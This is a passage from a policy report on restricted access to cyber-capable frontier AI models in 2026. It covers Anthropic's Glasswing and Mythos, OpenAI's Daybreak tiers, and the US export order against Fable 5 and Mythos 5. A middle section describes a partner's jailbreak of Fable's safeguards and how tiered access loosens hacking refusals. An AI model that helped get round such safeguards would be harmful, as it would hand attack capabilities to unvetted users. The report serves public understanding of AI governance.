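OpenAI accepts a passport, driving licence or residence permit, so Lin, the Chinese engineer on a work visa, could probably pass with a Californian licence. In *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI warns applicants that nobody can manually override a result and that it won't give details of a decision. Applicants can retry or appeal only if the notice they receive offers that option. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer complained of being locked out because a Taiwanese identity card was in Chinese and the account was in English. One complaint doesn't show how common such failures are, but foreigners are more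 likely to run into a language mismatch.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model, to find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

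The launch partners were ten companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and one non-profit, the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

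Anthropic chose the members. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any way for other organisations to challenge being left out.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* describes them as invited. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said each would first have to meet its security requirements, which it didn't specify. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

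Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune on the day. Mythos 5 followed in June, again only for selected organisations. That month Anthropic also released Fable 5 to the public. It was essentially the same model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that block or limit help with risky subjects such as hacking. Some accounts confuse the two Mythos models. For example, a legal briefing republished by Mondaq (2026) dates Mythos 5 to April.

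On 6 October Anthropic gave security teams a more regular way to get access by expanding its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers they can apply for. It said it would move Glasswing's members into one of the tiers.

### Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI let more people apply. In May 2026 it launched a cybersecurity programme called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* called it more open than Anthropic's but "still carefully gated". Access depended on a vetting scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI split into two tiers, Blue and Red, in August.

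OpenAI limits help with hacking in two ways. Its software screens requests and blocks suspicious ones, and it trains its models to refuse some of the requests that get through. Membership in the Blue tier removes the screening from OpenAI's general models but leaves most of the trained refusals. Red tier members can also use models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's strongest general model at the time, completed 1.5 per cent of them for ordinary customers and 2.0 per cent for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red members, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue membership therefore makes almost no difference for the most aggressive work, although it does help with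 jobs such as reviewing code or analysing a captured virus.

An individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid account, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also runs a know-your-customer check, as a bank would. Organisations describe their security work and may have to answer further questions. OpenAI asks them in *Request Daybreak Access* whether they are a government body or work for one.

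OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A well-known security company could show that ability more easily than a doctoral student could. Under OpenAI's contract terms, approved organisations must also cover its costs if someone sues over use of their access that breaks the rules, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A small non-profit might reasonably hesitate to accept those terms.

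The company decides alone in all of these schemes.

| Scheme | Who can join | What the company checks | What members receive | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | organisations using the API | identity document, sometimes business records | certain advanced models | no manual override; retry or appeal only if offered |
| Glasswing, April–June 2026 | invited organisations; open-source maintainers by application | security, importance of their software | Mythos Preview, with some free use | no published procedure |
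| Daybreak Blue | adults and organisations doing defensive work | identity, account security, intended use | fewer blocked requests on most general models | no override by support staff; retry only if offered |
| Daybreak Red | approved organisations | as for Blue, with stronger verification | specialised cyber models | no published appeal |

OpenAI also tells rejected individuals that its support staff can't explain the checks behind a decision. A security researcher at a large company wrote in a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that Anthropic's verification programme had accepted them instantly, while OpenAI's had turned them down with no way to escalate the case. OpenAI has admitted to a technical error in its verification process. It removed access from the Blue members affected and asked them to apply again, without promising to readmit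 them.

### The order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. He was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, describes the final version as scaled back.

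The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that defends civilian government networks 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme. It would work like this:

1. A developer asks the government to assess a model that is still in development.
2. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
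3. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get it early.

The 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, so the scheme includes an access list, and it sets no limit on how long access may stay restricted to those partners. The briefing on Mondaq omits this stage and describes the scheme as a review before public release.

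Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, accepts that the scheme is voluntary in form but points out how much lasting administrative machinery it creates. The lawyers on Mondaq doubted that it was voluntary in practice, because ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. Yet the same lawyers report that Anthropic had already shown the government a preview and worked with it on the risks. Other companies may conclude that they should cooperate, but that cooperating won't protect them.

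The classified test is a problem for outside research because nobody without a clearance can expect to see how officials set the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". At the San Francisco laboratory, the clearance requirement would exclude both Lin and Ravi, the Indian engineer with a green card. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* on 7 August, six days after the scheme's deadline, that many of the scheme's details were still confidential.

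### Twenty partners for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, before the scheme was due, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions, the strongest of which was Sol. It offered GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. OpenAI said that the government had asked for this limited preview and that the company had told the government who was taking part.

The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the number of partners at about 20 and reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI's account gives officials a smaller role, since a company can share a list of names without asking permission. If Bloomberg was right, officials could keep a customer off the list, a power that the order of 2 June had not given them. The partners' names don't appear to be public, so it is hard to tell what kind of organisation got access.

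The Next Web called the release the first practical test of the order, but the agencies still had five weeks to design the scheme. OpenAI was helping them develop it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. OpenAI agreed to the preview but wrote that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Engadget, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*).

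By 10 August OpenAI was writing about Sol as a model in ordinary use, so the access list can't have delayed most researchers by much more than six weeks.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September. It had rated the model's cyber danger "Critical", the top level on its own scale and one level above Sol's rating. This time ordinary customers could use the model, but with safeguards that block advanced hacking requests. Only Red members could have those safeguards reduced.

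Blue members get no more from Astra than other customers. If Astra refuses a request from a hospital's network defender, the defender has to switch to a weaker model, though OpenAI said in November that it was working on reducing refusals for Blue members too. Even Red members need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, and must connect to it from pre-registered internet addresses.

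This arrangement is better for a linguist or an economist than the access list for GPT-5.6, because they can use nearly all of the model's useful capabilities from the start. A computer security researcher may be worse off, because OpenAI has not said when it will lift the restriction.

### Which researchers got in

Anthropic named no universities among Glasswing's launch partners or the 150 organisations it added in June, though some may be among the members it didn't name. Neither group clearly included independent safety testers, who look for dangerous behaviour in other people's models. In June Anthropic listed them only as a priority for a later expansion.

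Foreign governments had more success getting access. In *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI reported that within a month it had set up trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA. These partners are public bodies with security duties, and an agreement with the Canadian government does not directly give a professor in Toronto access. In the US, CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, examined GPT-5.5 and its cyber version before release.

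Foreign access to Anthropic's model may have shrunk after June. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, reports that in September only American organisations could get Mythos 5.1, the next version. The site is a weak source, but Anthropic confirms that it limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations.

The conditions for Daybreak suit some academics better than others. Members may use it for defensive work on systems that they own or have permission to test. A professor looking for flaws in the university's own network should qualify. A researcher testing how readily the model helps attackers is studying the model itself, and it isn't clear that this counts as defensive work.

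### What an excluded researcher can't reproduce

Outsiders can check some of the companies' claims. Once a program's maintainers have fixed a flaw, anyone can examine the old code and confirm that the flaw was there. For unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a hash of each description. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but when Anthropic releases the text, readers can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. This serves the same purpose as Gregory Breit's promise in 1940 to print delayed physics papers with their original dates. A match proves that Anthropic had the description in April, but not that the model found the flaw without human help.

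Outsiders have a much harder time establishing how well the model works. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. To judge the model, a researcher would also want to know how many false reports it produced, but can't measure this without access. If it took 12,000 reports to find 10,000 real flaws, programmers could act on most of them, but if it took 200,000, then 19 out of 20 would waste their time.

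The published scores aren't always comparable either. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports hacking benchmark scores of 76.3 per cent for its newest restricted model and 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that the two companies' scores come from different tasks. Anthropic's model might be better, or its tasks might have been easier.

OpenAI's figure of 95.0 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber has a similar weakness, because it comes from a private test of a restricted model. Even a laboratory with Red membership couldn't let a journal's reviewer repeat the experiment on its account, since members may not share access with outsiders. Results can also become impossible to repeat when a model is withdrawn, and OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than eight months after releasing the full version.

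The loss is smaller for work that has nothing to do with security or biology. Fable 5.2, the public version, and Mythos 5.2, the restricted one, are the same underlying model. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. But when Fable does badly at a security task, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard intervened. Between April and June, before Fable existed, outsiders couldn't study the model at all.

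Nobody seems to have counted the projects that these lists stopped or delayed, so the size of the effect on research is unknown.

### The head start and who gets it

The companies argue that defenders need to find the flaws already in software before attackers do. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and some might release them without safeguards. Giving defenders the model early lets them repair software before that happens.

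The argument is good, but it depends on the flaws being fixed. Both companies say fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A flaw that a Glasswing member found in May and hadn't fixed by the following spring would be as useful to an attacker as before. OpenAI also said that many widely used open-source programs depend on very small teams, who already have to sort through thousands of reports, many of them wrong.

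A longer list protects more software but gives attackers more chances to get in. If each member has the same small chance p of letting an attacker use its account in a given year, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n members does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member added to a list carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one attacker gets access is about 5 per cent for 50 members, 18 per cent for 200 and 63 per cent for 1,000. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such tools, and a list that long would almost certainly let an attacker in. The company could cut off a misused account, but the risk is still a good reason to treat lists as temporary and work on safeguards strong enough for a public release, as Anthropic said it was doing. Vetting users also doesn't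 stop a model from causing damage on its own, a risk OpenAI acknowledged when it advised members to keep its cyber models in isolated systems.

The main complaint about fairness is that the lists favour large American firms. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were American. Apple and Microsoft have a strong claim to access, because repairs to their software protect people everywhere, including their competitors' customers. The claim is weaker for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and used the model for months while smaller rivals couldn't buy it. OpenAI's partner programme was more international, with firms such as Capgemini of France and Check Point of Israel, but it also gave the model to established companies, and their customers benefited only through the companies' products.

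Both companies put money towards smaller organisations. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators and others. OpenAI warns in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* that expressing interest guarantees neither money nor access to a model. The subsidies lower the price for approved applicants but don't help a foreign laboratory that OpenAI won't approve.

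OpenAI's published conditions for Daybreak do not mention citizenship, although the programme isn't available in every region. If the laboratory in San Francisco joined, its managers could give Ravi and Lin access on the same terms as Ellen, the American citizen. The Commerce Department's 12 June order to Anthropic would have treated Lin differently from the other two.

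## The American order against foreign users and staff, June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which offered AI companies help with checking their staff, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A week later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its newest models. The order was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. By the end of the month the department had loosened it for some organisations and then withdrawn it.

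### An offer of vetting and an idea for a ban

Most of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is about getting AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. But Trump also gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. He suggested several kinds of help, including intelligence about threats, practice attacks, better protection for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

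Trump didn't say whose backgrounds the agencies might check, or what should happen to someone who failed. The offer could still help a company that wants to keep its foreign staff. An ordinary background check on Lin, the Chinese engineer on a work visa, would turn up little about Lin's years in China, but an intelligence agency might know whether Lin's old laboratory worked for the Chinese military.

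NSPM-11 also replaced the October 2024 memorandum in which President Biden treated the entry of skilled AI workers as a national security priority. Trump's version has no instructions on visas. Its provisions on talent cover federal hiring, training, and a reserve of outside experts the government can call on.

Homeland Security News Wire, citing The Information, reports that some officials had suggested going much further by barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models altogether, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of the executive order of 2 June. That account does not name the officials or include any draft of the proposal.

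### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Commerce Department didn't publish the letter, but Bloomberg and Reuters both saw copies, so its main terms are better documented than the reasons for it.

Lutnick wrote that until further notice Anthropic must apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as Business Standard, carrying Bloomberg's report, quotes him. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. The order covered four acts, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a reposted trade-press article:

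- sending a model out of the United States
- moving it from one foreign country to another
- passing it on within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

Anthropic and most reporters described this as a ban on foreign nationals. Lutnick's term, "foreign person", is narrower, because in export law it leaves out green-card holders. The difference led to a false rumour that weekend that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had lost access to his own work at Anthropic because he wasn't American. Karpathy has a green card, and International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* corrected the rumour. The order also wouldn't have covered Ravi, the Indian engineer with a green card, but it would have covered Lin.

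Lutnick gave no facts to justify the restriction. Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick had warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* presents this as what officials feared. "Unacceptable risk" is also the standard in the regulation Lutnick was using, so anyone who invokes that regulation has to assert such a risk, and the phrase is not evidence that a foreign spy had used either model.

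### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

Anthropic disabled both models for all users that night. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by the law firm of an Anthropic customer, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. On either account, Anthropic had no time to build a system for checking nationality.

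Even several weeks might not have been enough. A company that sells a model usually has a customer's email address and payment details, which don't reveal citizenship. Lin's Californian driving licence wouldn't prove citizenship either, because noncitizens can get one. Ravi's Indian passport would be misleading, since he isn't a foreign person under the export rules. To sort its users correctly, Anthropic would have had to collect proof of citizenship, permanent residence or refugee status from every user, and it said that hundreds of millions of people used the model.

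Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig explained in the National Law Review that business customers would have been harder still to screen. Many of these customers reach the model only through Anthropic's API, from a sales tool or coding program that many employees share. If an American company has 50 engineers on one account, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of being a foreign person, the chance that none of them is a foreign person is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Even if Anthropic had cut off every customer outside the United States, it could still have been releasing the model to foreign persons through most accounts like this one.

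Only trusted partners had Mythos 5, so Anthropic could in principle have asked each of them to keep foreign staff away from the model. But the partners would have needed their own way of identifying foreign employees, and until they had one, any mistake could have exposed Anthropic to prosecution.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in arguing that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. Anthropic's servers were a very effective chokepoint, and the company shut off access within hours, but it had no way to keep access open for some people.

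### The foreign staff at Anthropic

Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that the order also covered Anthropic's own employees, many of whom are foreign nationals. Those affected lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for 18 days. The number affected does not seem to be public, and any count of foreign nationals would have to exclude green-card holders.

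There is little evidence of how much work this interrupted. NDTV's *US Order on AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* describes employees arguing over the government's motives and quotes one who wondered whether officials wanted the company to exist. That is evidence of poor morale, but it doesn't show that an experiment stopped or a release was delayed. It is also unclear whether American employees could keep using the two models internally after Anthropic disabled them for customers.

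Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to everyone, so a foreign engineer who used Claude mainly to write code could switch to one of them with some loss of quality. Foreign staff who trained the new models or worked on their safeguards had no substitute. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. At the time, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials almost every day about security.

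Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more concerned about how a lasting control would affect hiring. Other companies were worried too. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to his staff that weekend. He said OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that keeping America's lead in AI depended on hiring the best people from anywhere.

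Such an order would put Lin in a worse position than an ordinary controlled project would. An employer can usually keep a foreign engineer out of one repository and assign them other work. But if the controlled item is the company's main product, much of the company's work may involve it.

### What alarmed the government

Officials and Anthropic agree that someone had found a way around a model's safeguards (a jailbreak). They disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what the government had asked Anthropic to do.

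An unnamed administration official gave the first account, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, before sending the letter. The official also said that the models would have to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

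David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a similar account under his own name, which Rozenshtein summarises. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

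Anthropic responded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had given it only spoken evidence of one narrow bypass method, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It also said that before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a method that worked universally. Anthropic acknowledged that someone probably would eventually.

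The unnamed official spoke of a jailbreak of Mythos, while Sacks and Anthropic both spoke of one of Fable. The Fable account is more plausible because the two share the same underlying model, so bypassing Fable's safeguards could give the public abilities that Anthropic meant only for vetted partners.

Another explanation appeared within days. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a report that officials were partly reacting to a China-linked group's access to Mythos and feared the group might copy the model. Access by such a group would fit the regulation on foreign military intelligence much better than a jailbreak does. But the report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

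Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, took questions from a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk, and he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as the body that does such work. He gave no findings, so outsiders still can't judge whether Anthropic was playing down a serious flaw or the government had overreacted to a small one.

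Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. More than 80 had signed an open letter against the restrictions by one count, and more than 150 by another. They presumably hadn't seen any classified evidence, but they were qualified to judge whether finding flaws of this kind was routine defensive work.

Others suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Two weeks later it did ask OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, which suggests a wider concern about hacking, although this was a request rather than an order.

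Hoefer points out that Anthropic's defence works only if the test for government control is whether a model adds to what an enemy could already do. Under that test, the abilities of GPT-5.5 matter a great deal, but they hardly matter under a stricter test that covers any model with a dangerous ability. The case for the stricter test is that a capability can't be taken back once it has spread. This argument is strong for weights that anyone can copy, but weaker for a model on Anthropic's servers, because the company can turn it off.

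### The letter's legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on one company privately and at once. The bureau normally adds items to its control list by publishing a rule, often after asking for comments. Kessler told Congress that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications do.

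The Bureau had sent such letters before, including one to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Earlier letters usually concerned hardware and particular customers or countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign person in the world.

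Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law under which the Bureau had once considered controlling eleven kinds of AI. The section lets the department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, so it could be used to control something not yet on any list.

In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had complied with the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. If it hadn't, they asked what allowed it to skip that process. Kessler answered in July that an is-informed letter needed no interagency review. That answer helps the department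 only if its letter is valid on its other ground alone.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets the Bureau require a licence for any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be used by or diverted to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers, in a briefing on Mondaq, accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this ground some factual basis. But they know of no precedent for using the section to require a licence for every country and every foreign person.

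The department could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Canada without Anthropic being able to tell. That risk is a reason to worry about Canadian accounts, and perhaps to demand checks on them, but a much weaker reason to stop a French engineer in San Francisco from using the model, since Anthropic has hired the engineer and can investigate them.

### Is using a model an export?

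The hardest legal problem was the department's claim that giving someone access to a model is an export. Whether this is right depends on what the department was controlling, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three possibilities: the weights, the dangerous answers, and any use of the model.

| What the control covers | Whom it would reach | Best argument for it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | foreign employees who can get at the weights | the weights are the technology itself | ordinary users never receive them |
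| Dangerous answers | foreign users who receive such answers | the user actually gets the information | Lutnick named two models, not kinds of answers |
| Any use of the model | every foreign user and employee | a rival can train a copy on the answers | the Bureau had long treated remote use of software as outside the rules |

Controlling the weights is the easiest part of the order to defend legally. An employee who opens the weights file has the whole model, much as one who opens controlled source code has the whole program. But when a customer sends Fable a question, the weights stay on the server, so a control on them alone would not have affected public access. It would mainly have affected some of Anthropic's foreign staff, Lin's counterparts, whom the order kept from their own work.

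The argument about answers relies on the export rules' definition of technology, which covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and a user abroad would receive them in full. But most people don't ask a model for such information. Someone in Lisbon who asks Fable to explain a tax form gets nothing controlled, so the argument supports blocking certain answers or users, not everyone. To justify blocking everyone, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

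The claim that any use is an export has the most law against it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule requires a release of technology or source code. The Bureau explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user sees an answer, but not the model's weights, design or code. Mayer Brown adds that in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau treated remote use of software as outside the rules when the user received no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on the Bureau's website.

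In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the letter asked why Congress would need to grant a power the Bureau already had. The bill is reasonable but inconclusive evidence that the Bureau lacked this power, since legislators sometimes write a power into law just to remove doubt about it.

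The department's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If a rival can reproduce much of the model this way, then providing the answers may amount to releasing the technology. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss, because it has accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through distillation.

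Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its approximate source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code, not compiled programs. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing a compiled program a release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a model's answers one. But the exception for compiled programs applies only to foreign persons inside the United States. Sending a compiled program to Toronto is still an export, so the comparison would help Lin more than a user in Canada. The better argument for the Canadian user is that Anthropic sends no copy of the model abroad.

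A further defence, that the export rules exclude published software, looks weaker. Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable might qualify because Anthropic had made it so widely available, but Anthropic had sold access to Fable without letting anyone download it, and had never offered Mythos 5 to the public.

The department might still have won in court, because judges give the government considerable latitude on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) noted that some lawyers had expected the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic to fail quickly in court, and that it was still in force three months later. Rozenshtein called the legal basis for the export order plausible, which seems right for the weights and for some answers. But the department would have had difficulty reconciling a ban on all use by all foreigners with its own earlier statements.

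### The exemption of 26 June

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote again, this time to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", according to the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

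The exemption solved the sorting problem by basing access on employer rather than nationality. Lin could use Mythos 5 at an approved company without anyone applying for a licence, but would lose access by moving to an unlisted one. Lutnick had evidently decided he could trust the named employers to supervise their foreign staff. But Anthropic and its partners had also employed foreigners on 12 June, and he hadn't explained why those employees had needed to lose access.

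The new letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use the model with fewer safeguards but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which had more. This makes some sense if the government mainly feared that the public could get around Fable's safeguards, but little sense as a judgement about the staff.

Lutnick also kept the power to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress in addressing the risks and had agreed to work with the government on releases, but he did not explain what the company had changed.

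### The withdrawal and the lawsuit

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the decision as an exchange for security commitments. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic agreed among other things to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The unnamed official had given Axios a different condition on 12 June, that the government must first strengthen its own systems. The public record doesn't establish which of these mattered more to the timing.

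The withdrawal also ended the only known court challenge. Legion LegalTech, a litigation software start-up, had sued the government in Washington on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Legion had built its product around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under export law. It also invoked the informational materials exemption that bears on peer review for sanctioned institutes.

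Legion dropped the case once it regained access to the model, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export. In Daniel Bernstein's earlier lawsuit over encryption code, by contrast, several judges issued opinions in his favor before the case petered out.

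### Pressure on the next company

Anthropic said that officials should be able to block an unsafe release under a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, but that the June order had met none of those conditions. Rozenshtein also called on Congress to write proper standards.

Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier models. In the meantime, he said, companies knew that the Bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the June executive order, although that path is supposed to be voluntary.

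Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. The Bureau's record gives his complaint some support. By July it hadn't added anyone to its public Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 by CSIS's count.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau could instead publish the technical features that worry it and place models with those features in a temporary category of its control list, as it did in 2020 with software for analysing satellite images. Companies would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence and whether they had to keep foreign staff away from the model.

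The Bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access covers only chips, so, unlike the June letter, it wouldn't stop a French engineer in San Francisco from using a model.

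## Government testers: British access and American secrecy, August–November 2026

By the time Jeffrey Kessler cited CAISI to defend the June order, White House officials had told the testing centre to stop publishing its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was still publishing its findings, often on American models it had tested before release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. It reportedly dropped the request within weeks.

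### How AISI came to test American models

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, the year it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised this weakness in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

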